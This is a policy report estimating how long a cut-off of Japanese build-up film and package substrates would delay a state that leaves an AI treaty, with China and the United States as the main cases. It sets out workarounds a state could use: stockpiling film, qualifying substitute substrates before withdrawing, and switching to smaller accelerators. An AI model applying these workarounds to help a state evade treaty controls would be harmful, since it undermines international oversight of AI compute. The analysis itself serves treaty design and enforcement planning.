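The simplest way to save film is to go back to smaller accelerators. TrendForce estimates that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra package holds about 7,470 mm² of silicon and memory, compared with 2,739 mm² for the earlier Blackwell. Designers keep enlarging packages because dies exchange data much faster inside a package than between packages. Splitting one package into two moves some of the data traffic between dies onto the network.

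Suppose eight large accelerators, each with two logic dies and eight memory stacks, share the work on one layer of a neural network. The state replaces them with sixteen small ones, each with one die and four stacks, so total computing power and memory stay the same. The accelerators must repeatedly add up their partial results and share the total, an operation called all-reduce. In the common ring method, t accelerators with results of size S together send

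V = 2(t − 1)S

In an all-reduce of S bytes, eight large accelerators send 14S in total and sixteen small ones send 30S, so network traffic rises 2.14 times. Each small accelerator sends only 7 percent more than a large one. All-reduce takes 7 percent longer if the small accelerators' links are as fast as the large ones', and 2.14 times as long if they are half as fast.

The effect of this delay depends on how much time the large cluster already spent communicating. Twenty percent is an illustrative share, and a model by Hu and colleagues implies a much higher one. In their model of training GPT-3 on 16,384 H100s, raising link speed from 900 gigabytes to 2 terabytes per second cut training time by 36.9 percent. If link speed affects only the time spent communicating over those links, that communication took 67 percent of training time at the lower speed.

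The following figures show how many small accelerators would match one million large ones, which need 340,000 m² of film. They use the earlier estimate of 120,000 m² per million boards of 5,000 mm² with 14 layers, and assume that computing stops during communication:

| Time spent communicating in the large cluster | Links of each small accelerator | Small accelerators needed | Film (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
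| 20% | Full speed | 2.03 million | 243,000 |
| 20% | Half speed | 2.46 million | 295,000 |
| 67% | Full speed | 2.10 million | 252,000 |
| 67% | Half speed | 3.53 million | 424,000 |

Smaller packages save film in three of these cases but use 25 percent more in the last. That case is probably too pessimistic, because real training programs overlap much of their communication with computing. But the extra links would require more network switches, whose chips also sit on ABF substrates.

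A die taken from a two-die package would normally keep half the package's links. The edge that faced the other die could hold more, but using it would mean redesigning the die. Some small designs already exist. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two dies like the one in its earlier 910B, so Huawei could return to the single-die version without designing a new processor.

The state could also use fewer memory stacks per accelerator. The trillion-parameter model from the earlier example fits on 84 accelerators with 192 gigabytes each, or 167 with 96 gigabytes each, and both numbers are small fractions of a 10,000-accelerator cluster. The bigger loss is speed, because halving the stacks also halves memory bandwidth, so the logic dies sit idle for longer. A state might accept the slowdown if HBM were scarcer than substrates.

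### What could a state use within a year?

Smaller packages would be available first. A state that already made single-die accelerators could make more of them. A new substrate layout for existing dies would need at least one 15-week round of tests.

A resin substrate with glass cloth might also be ready within a year, at least in a moderate size, because the processor would not have to change and the factories already exist. Designing the board would take a few months, and two or three rounds of tests would take another 30 to 45 weeks. Ceramic could probably supply smaller numbers on a similar schedule. For illustration, a factory that fired 1,000 ceramic panels a week would make about 146,000 good modules a year, enough for a large cluster but far short of a million accelerators.

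Direct mounting would probably take longer. Nvidia had sample boards in 2025 but was still choosing partners in 2026, even though it had access to the best suppliers. Glass substrates need new equipment and, in most designs, still use the same film. A wafer-scale processor needs a new chip, new assembly machines and new software. Cerebras showed its first one in 2019, three to four years after the company was founded.

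These times are counted from the start of development, which could come well before ABF supplies are withdrawn. Developing a coarse resin or ceramic substrate would look like an ordinary commercial project, and a state that expected a cut-off could finish testing one while still buying ABF.

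## What happened when packaging materials were cut off before?

Since the early 1990s, chipmakers have several times lost, or feared losing, a packaging material or chemical, and they have nearly always kept producing. None of these episodes closely matches a Japanese refusal to sell build-up film to a state that has left an AI treaty, but five of them give some idea of how long stocks last and how quickly substitutes arrive.

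| | 1993 fire | 2011 earthquake | 2019 controls | 2021–22 shortage | 2026 cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What buyers lost | Epoxy resin for chip packages | BT resin laminates | Easy access to three chip chemicals | Nothing, but demand outgrew supply of ABF substrates | 30% of film deliveries to mainland China |
| Share of world supply | About 60% | 50% or more | Japan made 70–90%, but the controls covered one buyer country | None | About 4% |
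| Stocks | One to three months | One to two months | One to three months | Small | Unknown |
| Length | About five months | About two months | Weeks or months until the first licences; controls lasted 44 months | About two years | Apparently continuing in November 2026 |
| Effect on chip output | No known stoppage; memory prices jumped | No known stoppage | No known stoppage | Late deliveries and lost sales | None reported by early December |
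| How it ended | Rivals raised output, then the plant restarted | Repairs | Diplomatic settlement | PC demand fell | – |

Several of the stock figures are rough estimates from the time. They are good enough for a simple calculation. Suppose buyers hold enough material for K months of normal use and lose a share s of their supply, while other suppliers make up a share r. Stocks run out after

t = K / (s − r)

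months. Two months' stock lasts four months if buyers lose half their supply and nobody makes up the difference. It lasts ten months if other suppliers replace 30 percentage points of the lost half. A complete Japanese cut-off of film would remove at least 95 percent of China's supply, so two months' stock would last barely two months.

### The fire and the earthquake

On 4 July 1993 an explosion and fire wrecked a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, in western Japan. The plant supplied about 60 percent of the world's high-purity cresol novolac epoxy, the main resin in the black moulding compound that surrounds the die in an ordinary plastic chip package. Memory buyers panicked, and spot prices for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, roughly doubled in some markets within weeks.

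The physical shortage was much smaller than those prices suggested. Losing 60 percent of supply for five months would leave the industry short by three months' worth of resin, and companies along the supply chain already held one to three months' worth as resin or finished compound. Other resin makers raised their output, some with technical help from Sumitomo. Sumitomo itself was making the resin again by the end of the year. No large chipmaker seems to have stopped production. World chip sales rose about 29 percent in 1993, although higher memory prices account for part of the increase.

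The earthquake of 11 March 2011 stopped a Mitsubishi Gas Chemical plant in Fukushima Prefecture that made laminates from BT resin, the older substrate material used for phone and memory chips. Estimates of the company's share of world supply ranged from about half to 90 percent. Substrate makers and packaging companies in Taiwan had enough laminate for one to two months. The company restarted part of its production within weeks, and output was roughly back to normal in May.

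If Mitsubishi Gas Chemical's share was 50 percent, a complete two-month stoppage would have deprived its customers of one month's worth of laminate, which their stocks could cover. At 90 percent, they would have lost 1.8 months' worth, and some would have run out. Switching suppliers at short notice was hard, partly because the earthquake also stopped plants belonging to Hitachi Chemical, a competing laminate maker. Mitsubishi Gas Chemical later built a second BT laminate plant in Thailand. Ajinomoto's third film site will be in Japan, like its first two, so it has not spread its risk in the same way.

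Both accidents caused only short disruptions because the suppliers wanted to restore supply. Sumitomo helped its competitors because a long shortage might have driven customers to other materials permanently. In a cut-off, Ajinomoto would not share its recipes, and its engineers would stop helping Chinese substrate makers adjust their production lines. Those makers would have to rely on their stocks until a substitute worked, and getting one to work would probably take longer than repairing a factory.

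Unlike the chipmakers of 1993 and 2011, who had no warning, a state withdrawing from the treaty chooses when to leave, so it can fill its freezers with film and test other films beforehand. The accidents are therefore a poor guide to how long a cut-off would last, but they are reasonable evidence that the industry's ordinary stocks can cover a month or two.

### Japan's controls on South Korea

The nearest precedent for a deliberate cut-off is Japan's dispute with South Korea, which concerned three chemicals used to make chips and displays, not to package them. From 4 July 2019, Japanese companies needed a separate licence for each shipment of these chemicals to South Korea, whereas one licence had previously covered many shipments. Reviewing an application could take up to 90 days.

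The products were hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to etch and clean wafers; photoresists for EUV lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible displays. Japan justified the measure by saying that South Korea's export controls were too weak, but most observers connected it to a dispute over South Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour.

In the first five months of 2019, Japan supplied about 94 percent of South Korea's fluorinated polyimide imports and 92 percent of its photoresist imports, but only 44 percent of its hydrogen fluoride imports. Chipmakers reportedly had one to three months' supply of the most critical chemicals, and executives flew to Japan to look for more.

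Japan granted the first photoresist licence after about five weeks. It approved exports of hydrogen fluoride gas at the end of August but did not approve the liquid until November. If South Korean companies had two months' stock and lost 44 percent of their supply, they could have lasted about four and a half months without a new source, roughly as long as the liquid licence took. They also bought more from China and Taiwan in the meantime. Samsung and SK Hynix, the country's main chipmakers, reported no production losses.

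South Korea found replacements for some materials faster than for others. The chemical maker Soulbrain already produced hydrogen fluoride, and by early 2020, about six months after the controls began, it could make large quantities of a very pure liquid grade. Display makers switched even sooner because they could accept a less pure product. Samsung reportedly first used a South Korean EUV photoresist in mass production in 2022, more than three years after the controls began.

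Build-up film is much more like photoresist than hydrogen fluoride. Hydrogen fluoride is a single compound that a supplier mostly has to purify. Photoresist and ABF are both mixtures whose ingredients affect one another, and customers tune their processes to a particular version. South Korea's experience therefore fits the three or more years that build-up films have taken under ordinary commercial conditions. But it doesn't set a minimum, because South Korean companies could still buy Japanese resist and didn't need to accept a bad substitute.

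They could also buy from Japanese companies' operations abroad. Samsung reportedly obtained EUV resist from a Belgian joint venture of JSR, a leading Japanese resist maker, because Japan's controls did not cover the venture. China probably could not get build-up film this way. Quartr describes Ajinomoto's production network as decentralised, with sites in Japan, China, Taiwan and the United States, but nearly all the world's film comes from Japan, so the foreign sites probably provide technical support or finish film shipped from there. If China seized a site that cut or even coated film, it would still need Ajinomoto's varnish.

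Japan eased the photoresist rule in December 2019 but kept the rest of the controls until March 2023, when the two governments settled the dispute and South Korea dropped its complaint at the World Trade Organization. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride had already fallen by about 85 percent between 2018 and 2020. Japanese suppliers lost sales to competitors such as Soulbrain even though their government never banned the exports.

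A treaty cut-off would differ from Japan's restrictions in purpose as well as strictness. Japan wanted to put pressure on a trading partner while keeping most of the trade, and it issued licences once the paperwork was complete. Treaty members would want to block the supply of film for as long as possible. South Korea kept its factories open, which shows that buyers can manage a few months of slow licences, but a long cut-off would be much harder to withstand.

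### The ABF substrate shortage of 2021 and 2022

In 2021 and 2022 the chip industry ran short of package substrates. People working from home bought more PCs and used more cloud services, and substrate makers had so little spare capacity that it did not take a factory closure to cause a shortage. *Shares of this obscure chip component supplier have surged by over 1200%* (Wu and Mochizuki, 2021) traces the makers' caution about adding capacity to earlier losses they did not want to repeat. Sales of ABF substrates had boomed in the early 2000s, then slumped later in the decade as smartphones displaced PCs.

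Substrates then cost between about 50 cents and just over $20 per chip, but a missing one could hold up a processor worth hundreds of dollars. Broadcom told customers in 2021 that they would wait 70 weeks for its main router chips, up from 63, because it could not get enough substrates. Intel warned that July that shortages of substrates and other components would reduce its revenue from PC processors. That revenue fell by about 4 percent in the next quarter. This is the only one of the five cases in which missing packaging materials clearly reduced sales of finished chips.

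Companies with enough money and bargaining power grew despite the shortage. AMD paid its suppliers to build capacity reserved for its own chips, and its revenue rose 68 percent in 2021. Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which includes its accelerators, rose 58 percent in the year to January 2022. Wu and Mochizuki report that automotive chipmakers struggled to get priority because they had less influence with substrate makers than Intel did.

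A withdrawing state could order that accelerators get priority, but the shortage of 2021 and 2022 suggests that they would get some priority even without an order, because the buyers with the most valuable chips can pay the most. Governments planning a partial cut-off should therefore expect accelerators to run short last.

Companies also found capacity that was not included in the headline figures. Intel's suppliers had been attaching capacitors, small components that steady the power supply, to its substrates. Intel took over that work at its own factory in Vietnam, which let the suppliers deliver substrates sooner. It credited the change with about $2 billion of sales in 2021 that it might otherwise have lost. Engineers in a withdrawing state would look for similar gains, probably with more urgency.

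The shortage ended much sooner than people in the industry expected. In September 2021, sources told Wu and Mochizuki that supply would stay tight until at least 2025, and Unimicron had already allocated most of its ABF substrate capacity up to that year. Citigroup expected supply to grow by 16 percent a year through 2024 and demand by 18 to 19 percent. If supply and demand started out equal, those rates would produce a gap of only 5 to 8 percent after three years, so a modest fall in demand was enough to close it. World PC shipments fell by about 16 percent in 2022, and by 2023 substrate makers had idle lines. Nan Ya PCB's spokesman had expected demand to exceed supply until 2023, and the company's revenue fell by about a third that year.

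A weak PC market would provide less relief in 2026. *AI封装升级驱动 供给刚性缺口下国产替代窗口已至* (Zhongtai Securities, 2026), a Chinese broker's note, cites Ajinomoto figures showing that PCs fell from 45 percent of demand for its film in fiscal 2017 to 20 percent in fiscal 2025, while servers and network equipment rose from 40 to 70 percent. If film use falls in line with shipments, another 16 percent drop in PCs would free about 3 percent of the world's film, compared with 7 percent at the 2017 share. A state that cut PC production to make up for a cut-off would therefore free less film than it would have a few years ago, unless its factories still made mostly boards for PCs.

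### The reported cut to China in 2026

The fifth case involves the film itself. In mid-August 2026, Ajinomoto was reported to be cutting deliveries to customers in mainland China by 30 percent. On 18 August Li called ABF the latest pressure point in China's campaign for self-reliance in semiconductors, and a day later James reported that Ajinomoto had told its Chinese customers about the cut. The reports are based on notices that customers are said to have received. None of those notices seems to be public, and Ajinomoto has apparently neither confirmed nor denied the cut.

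According to Zhongtai, the stated reason for the cut was that Ajinomoto expected to be short of capacity. The headline on James's report connects the cut to China's restrictions on rare earth exports, but only by noting that the restrictions came first. If Zhongtai's account is right, scarcity explains the cut better than the restrictions do. But both accounts are secondhand, and Zhongtai writes for investors in Chinese film makers, who gain when Japanese supply looks unreliable. A company might also prefer to give a commercial reason for a political decision.

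The amount of film involved is large for China but small by world standards. Mainland China buys about 14 percent of the world's film, so 30 percent of its supply is roughly 4 percent of the total. Zhongtai estimates that the world used 14.17 million m² of build-up film in 2024, which is above the highest estimate considered so far. Dividing QYResearch's market figure of $514 million by this area gives a price of about $36 per square metre. That is close to the $40 suggested by the accounts of the Chinese substrate maker Leading Interconnect, so Zhongtai's estimate looks believable.

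On that basis, mainland factories used about 1.97 million m² of film in 2024. A 30 percent cut would remove 590,000 m² a year and leave 1.38 million. That would be enough for four million large accelerators if all of it were of a suitable grade and the factories made nothing else. The cut could still badly hurt a company whose customers make PCs or cars.

### Shortage or retaliation?

Demand gives Ajinomoto a plausible commercial motive. The broker Zhongtai says Ajinomoto's two factories are running at high load, customers have reserved part of its capacity into 2027, and new orders take more than six months to arrive. Zhongtai expects world demand for film to reach 41.24 million m² in 2028, almost three times the 2024 figure. Ibiden expects advanced substrates to grow from 80 by 80 mm in 2025 to 110 by 110 mm in 2028, and their build-up layers to increase from nine to 12 on each side. With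 both changes, each substrate would need about 2.5 times as much film.

Song's industry sources provide some independent support. They described the priority for AI products a week after the first reports of the cut, though they did not mention China. Chinese factories make many boards for PCs, cars and ordinary network equipment, so serving AI customers first would reduce deliveries to China even if Ajinomoto had no political aim.

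The main evidence against this explanation is a June forecast by Ajinomoto's chief executive, reported in DIGITIMES, that existing capacity would be enough until 2030. A shortage two months later would be odd. Demand may have grown faster than the company expected, or the chief executive may have been counting on extra shifts that had not started.

The small size of the cut also raises doubts. If demand grows by 31 percent a year, as Zhongtai's forecast implies, the film taken from China would cover only about eight weeks of growth. A cut to mainland China alone would therefore do very little to relieve a world shortage. It would make more sense as one of several reductions, but there are no comparable reports of cuts to customers in Taiwan or South Korea.

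Politics could have influenced which customers lost film. Relations between China and Japan had been poor since the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan in November 2025. Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical*, report that China's deposits on Japanese dichlorosilane took effect on 8 September and apply to suppliers including Shin-Etsu Chemical and Denal Silane. The measure is provisional, pending a final ruling.

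The deposits began three weeks after the film reports, but they are unlikely to be only China's response to the cut. An anti-dumping investigation usually takes months to reach a provisional ruling, so this one must have started earlier. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, protested and promised to "respond appropriately". Japan has announced no restriction on film in response, although a private request to Ajinomoto would leave no public record.

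Allocation during a shortage seems more likely to be the main cause. It fits the reason Ajinomoto reportedly gave, as well as the priority for AI products and the long delivery times, while the case for retaliation depends mostly on timing. Order data by customer would help settle the question. If Ajinomoto was only rationing film, factories in Taiwan that make simple PC boards should have lost some too, and mainland factories that make AI boards should have kept most of theirs. If the cut was political, it should have depended more on where a factory was than on what it made, and it should ease when relations improve.

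Whether the cut was political or a result of rationing matters for an AI treaty because only a political cut would be evidence of Japan's willingness to act. It would mean that Ajinomoto had already withheld film from China, quickly and without a new law, during a dispute much less serious than a broken treaty.

### Effects by December 2026

No mainland substrate maker seems to have reported a stopped production line by early December. This is weak evidence that the cut is harmless, because a partial loss drains stocks slowly. If factories held two months' supply and lost 30 percent of their deliveries from mid-August, they would run out in early March 2027. With one month's supply they would run out in late November, so the first shortages might only just be appearing. Factories could also make their film last longer by dropping their least profitable boards, which outsiders could easily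 mistake for an ordinary change in orders.

The visible effects so far are mostly among investors and would-be competitors. Zhongtai says that Chinese buyers now worry more about whether they can get film than about its price, and it raises the possibility that Ajinomoto will stop supplying them. It also reports that Huazheng and Newfield, a subsidiary of Lotus Holdings, have delivered small amounts of film, while Guangdong EPS and other companies are still sending samples to customers. Huazheng had small orders for phone parts well before August, so the cut can't explain all of these deliveries.

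## How much delay would a cut-off add to a buildup?

After a complete cut-off, the withdrawing state would draw on its stocks of film and boards until a substitute was ready. It would lose time only if those stocks ran out while it still had dies and memory to mount on boards. Three numbers determine how long production would stop.

W is the number of months after withdrawal until the state has logic wafers, memory and assembly lines ready. S is the number of months of accelerator production that its usable stocks cover. Q is the number of months until substitutes arrive in volume. The state starts using its stocks in month W and exhausts them in month W + S, so production halts for

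H = max(0, Q − W − S)

months. S leaves out film that will expire before month W, film of the wrong grade, and boards made for another chip. It also depends on the pace of the buildup, since a stock that lasts a small programme a year might last a large one a month. Q counts from the day of withdrawal, so a state can shorten it by testing substitutes before it leaves.

Suppose substitutes take 18 months, the other inputs take 12, and stocks cover three months. The stocks run out in month 15 and production halts for three months. If substitutes take 36 months and the other inputs take six, the same stocks run out in month 9 and production halts for 27 months. If substitutes take 18 months but memory takes 24, production doesn't halt, because the substitutes arrive six months before the state needs them.

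### Poor substitutes and catching up

A bad film or an inexperienced factory would usually slow production without stopping it. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, faces this with HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report that only 20 to 30 percent of its chips are usable, against about 70 percent at the market leader, SK Hynix. CXMT would therefore get 29 to 43 percent as many good chips as SK Hynix from the same number of wafers. It planned to start production anyway, because Chinese customers can't get enough memory elsewhere.

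Let R be the number of accelerators the state could make each month if it had enough boards, and let substitutes supply boards for f × R accelerators a month. If stocks don't cover the whole cluster, the state completes N accelerators in month

T(N) = max[W + N/R, Q + (N/R − S)/f]

The first term is the month when the dies and memory for the last accelerator are ready, and the second is the month when its board is ready. If stocks cover the whole cluster, only the first term applies and the cut-off causes no delay.

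The next table applies the formula to the three cases above, with R at 100,000 a month and a cluster of one million accelerators. The third case assumes no stocks, because film bought before withdrawal would be about two years old.

| Q | W | S | Halt (months) | Delay if f = 0.5 | Delay if f = 1 | Delay if f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 36 | 6 | 3 | 27 | 34 | 27 | 23.5 |
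| 18 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A cluster of 300,000 would be on time in all of these cases. In the first two, the stocks cover it. In the third, the state can stockpile boards for six months while it waits for memory, so even at half speed it has 300,000 when the memory arrives. At that speed, a cluster of up to 600,000 would also be on time.

The last column shows that the delay can be shorter than the halt. Fabs continue making dies and memory during the halt, and both keep well in dry storage. If boards then arrive twice as fast as new memory, and the assembly lines can keep up, the state works through the backlog.

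Whether low yield reduces f depends on spare capacity. If the substrate factories are running at full capacity and their yield falls from 70 to 35 percent, f falls by half. A state with idle lines can compensate by processing more panels, as long as it has enough film.

### What limits Chinese output?

Memory seems to be the main limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of accelerators, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, and only about a sixth will use HBM made in China:

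| Ascend model | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and on two Chinese makers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. In Epoch AI's model, CXMT's monthly wafer starts for HBM rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could then produce chips in 2028 with the combined computing power of about one million Nvidia H100s.

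The estimate for 2026 may be too high. In late October, CXMT was still up to two months away from limited production of HBM3E. A month later, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. TrendForce relays a report that CXMT plans a large expansion in 2027.

Prices also suggest that memory is scarce. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), the 950DT cost more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) in September, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier.

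Advanced logic wafers are the other likely limit. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call capacity at the chipmaker SMIC a more immediate constraint than chip design. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's view of memory, because they compare wafers with design, not memory. SMIC expects the whole AI chip supply chain to stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*).

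Huawei is better supplied with wafers than its competitors. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* puts its share of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 43 percent. SemiAnalysis forecast that capacity at 60,000 wafers a month, so Huawei would get about 26,000. SemiAnalysis thought that at most 20,000 would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies a month. Some of Huawei's wafers go into phone processors, but memory still looks like the tighter limit for the company. Smaller designers may be short of both wafers and memory.

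Epoch AI assumes that HBM will remain the limit through 2028. It treats its figures as upper bounds because logic or packaging could run short first, and it doesn't estimate substrate supply separately.

The 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM each need about a third of a square metre of film. That comes to 82,000 m², only 4 percent of what mainland factories used in 2024. Chinese film makers already produce almost 100,000 m² a year if their share of domestic demand is at James's upper limit, although nobody has shown that their film works on large boards.

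### Results for China

No AI treaty exists yet, so Epoch AI's 2028 forecast is a better basis for R than 2026 output. By then, each Huawei accelerator should be equivalent to about one H100, which makes R about 83,000 a month. A treaty that capped chip production would lower R and make film stocks last longer.

W depends on what the fabs are doing when the state leaves. If they are already making accelerators under inspection, W is zero. If they are making other chips, the state has to start new wafers. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar chips. Fabs that had been shut down would take longer to restart. A 24-month wait would be enough to remove most of the effect of a cut-off.

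Ordinary film stocks of one to two months would cover two to four months of accelerator production if a third of the film were suitable. If all of it were suitable, a two-month stock would cover almost 12 months. A deliberate one-year reserve would cover about 23 months even if only a third were suitable, provided factories pressed the film into boards before it expired.

An emergency film programme would take between four months and two years. Adding an assumed two months to make boards in quantity gives a Q of six to 26 months. The middle estimate is 12 months, because a coarse board with glass cloth in every layer, which needs no build-up film, might be ready by then even if the film still had faults.

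Losing only foreign boards would add much less delay. Existing mainland plants could switch to a new accelerator board in four to six months, and some may already supply Huawei, in which case Q is close to zero.

In the widest cut-off, China would also lose core materials, machines and spare parts. If engineers changed the film and the core together, they would struggle to tell which had caused a failure, and three more emergency rounds of tests would add about seven months. Chinese companies could still supply some low-expansion glass cloth. CFi.CN's *AI载板国产突破在即* (2026) names two, Honghe and Sinoma, that mass-produce it and sell into the supply chain of a Taiwanese laminate maker.

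The table below gives the resulting halts in months, with the middle estimate first and the range in brackets. The one to three months of finished boards in the second row are an assumption.

| What China loses | Q | S | Halt if W = 0 | Halt if W = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film only | 12 (6–26) | 4 (2–12) | 8 (0–24) | 0 (0–16) |
| Foreign substrates only | 4 (0–6) | 2 (1–3) | 2 (0–5) | 0 |
| Both, with core materials, machines and spare parts | 19 (13–33) | 4 (2–12) | 15 (1–31) | 7 (0–23) |

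The ranges are wide mainly because nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how close their films are to working. Each range combines all the best values at one end and all the worst at the other, so results near either end are unlikely.

Losing access to machines would add less delay than one might expect. Wu (2026), in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*, says equipment is becoming the main limit on substrate supply, but that limit matters most to companies that are expanding. Once fully equipped, Leading Interconnect's first Shenzhen factory could make about 2.2 million large substrates a year at a 30 percent yield, more than twice as many as China's HBM supply could use in 2028. A buildup of ten million accelerators would need many more machines, but it would also need far more memory than China is likely to have.

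The halt delays only large clusters. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 34,000 m² of film, which China's factories normally use in six days. Even if only a third of their film were suitable, their ordinary stocks would easily cover this. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and two panels would supply enough boards to exceed that limit.

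A cluster of one million takes 12 months to build at the 2028 pace if W is zero. In the middle case for a film cut-off, it would be four months late if substitute boards arrived twice as fast as memory, eight months late if they arrived as fast as memory, and 16 months late if they arrived half as fast. If W is eight months, the cluster would be late only if substitutes arrived more slowly than memory.

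The amount of film produced could matter more than when the first usable roll arrives. If a Chinese film works after 12 months but its makers still produce only 100,000 m² a year, they could supply enough for the boards of about 24,000 accelerators a month, and the million-accelerator cluster would be about 28 months late. But a government would presumably order more coating lines during the trials, since one fast line could cover the whole shortfall.

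### Results for the United States

A film cut-off would hardly affect the United States directly, because it has almost no large substrate factories to use the film. Its chip designers buy finished substrates made in Asia. If Japan refused to sell film to American companies but kept supplying Taiwan and South Korea, the designers would still get their substrates.

Losing the boards would cause a much longer delay. Building a new plant takes 30 months at the slow end of what Leading says is possible in China, and 49 months at the pace of Ibiden's Ono plant. Neither figure includes the time to reach a good yield on large boards. The contracts Wang describes, which reserve substrate capacity through 2028, would not help if Asian governments banned the exports.

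The next table assumes up to three months of stocks, and another year of work if the United States also had to replace foreign machines. The last column assumes that building HBM and packaging plants at home would take two to four years.

| What the United States loses | Q | Halt if W = 0 | Halt if W = 24–48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign substrates only | 30–49 | 27–49 | 0–25 |
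| Both, with machines and spare parts | 42–61 | 39–61 | 0–37 |

A W of zero is unrealistic for the United States. Taiwan packages most American accelerators, so it could not withhold the boards and still deliver finished packages. It could sell dies already joined to interposers, but a government that banned sales of bare boards would be very unlikely to allow that. South Korea would probably stop selling HBM too. Popa cites Counterpoint Research's estimate that SK Hynix and Samsung took 83 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and the American company Micron took 18 percent (the shares are rounded). Micron makes much of its memory in Asia.

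The United States would therefore have to wait for memory and packaging as well as boards, and substrates might not lengthen the delay. Cerebras' wafer-scale processors would not need the boards or the HBM, but TSMC makes their wafers in Taiwan.

Existing accelerators would matter more than new ones. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. If the United States withdrew and kept 5 percent of that year's output, it would have more than a million H100-equivalents without importing any more boards. A cut-off could still stop it from replacing worn-out accelerators or building much larger clusters.

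### The case that substrates would delay China

This case is strongest if China leaves a treaty that let it keep producing accelerators, so W is zero. China's stocks could be low by then, because a supplier that is rationing film can't sell it a large reserve, and Song's sources say Ajinomoto is rationing. If usable stocks last two months and a substitute takes 36 months, roughly the commercial pace so far, production halts for 34 months.

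Li, who compares film with lithography machines, is one analyst who holds this view. DIGITIMES's *AI chip boom strains ABF substrate supply chain* makes the broader claim that the industry's next bottleneck is shifting from wafers and HBM to ABF substrates. But it describes the world market, where Nvidia's suppliers make far more HBM than CXMT can, so substrates could limit Nvidia's production while memory still limits Huawei's.

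The case gets stronger as Chinese memory improves. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI projects that Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes more powerful accelerators by then, so this would be about 3 to 4.5 million units. They would need 1 to 1.5 million m² of film, half to three-quarters of what mainland factories used in 2024. Ordinary stocks of film, which would last four months in 2028, would last about one month in 2030.

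Larger packages would raise that figure. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028, but Epoch AI expects denser transistors to raise performance by only about 20 percent. Huawei would have to get most of the rest from larger dies or more dies in each package. If performance grew in proportion to logic area, each package would need about 3.3 times as much logic area and a bigger board to hold it. Huawei could also use slower memory, as in the 950PR, to make more accelerators, which would use up film faster.

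### The case that they would not

The opposing case starts from the same HBM figures. Through 2028, China would use so little film for accelerators that it could divert what it needed from other products. It also has substrate factories and several films in trials, and it would have a year to prepare if the treaty requires notice. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both identify HBM as the limit on Ascend production, although neither considers an embargo on film.

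CITIC Securities (2026), in *深度受益于载板化升级趋势 国产ABF载板蓄势待发*, is optimistic about the boards themselves, arguing that Chinese makers of ABF substrates can now move into full volume production. But the broker writes for investors, and company results are less impressive. CFi.CN (2026), in *深南电路ABF载板放量在即 AI订单驱动产能爬坡*, cites a forecast that Shennan Circuits will sell more than 600 million yuan (about $89 million) of ABF substrates in 2026, equal to about 8 percent of mainland production in 2025, and reports that the business isn't yet profitable. In October, Fastprint's ABF business was still bringing in customers and contributing no profit, according to CFi.CN's *兴森科技26Q3业绩翻倍 ABF载板放量在即* (2026).

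Weak profits would not stop a government, and the larger foreign-owned plants would still be on its territory. Film is the weak point in this case, because most of those factories still use ABF and CITIC's argument is about boards. If the withdrawal came before about 2028, scarce memory and ordinary stocks would probably give China enough time to adapt for all but the largest clusters. If it came around 2030, with plentiful memory and accelerator production already running, the same would be true only if a Chinese film had already passed its trials on large boards.
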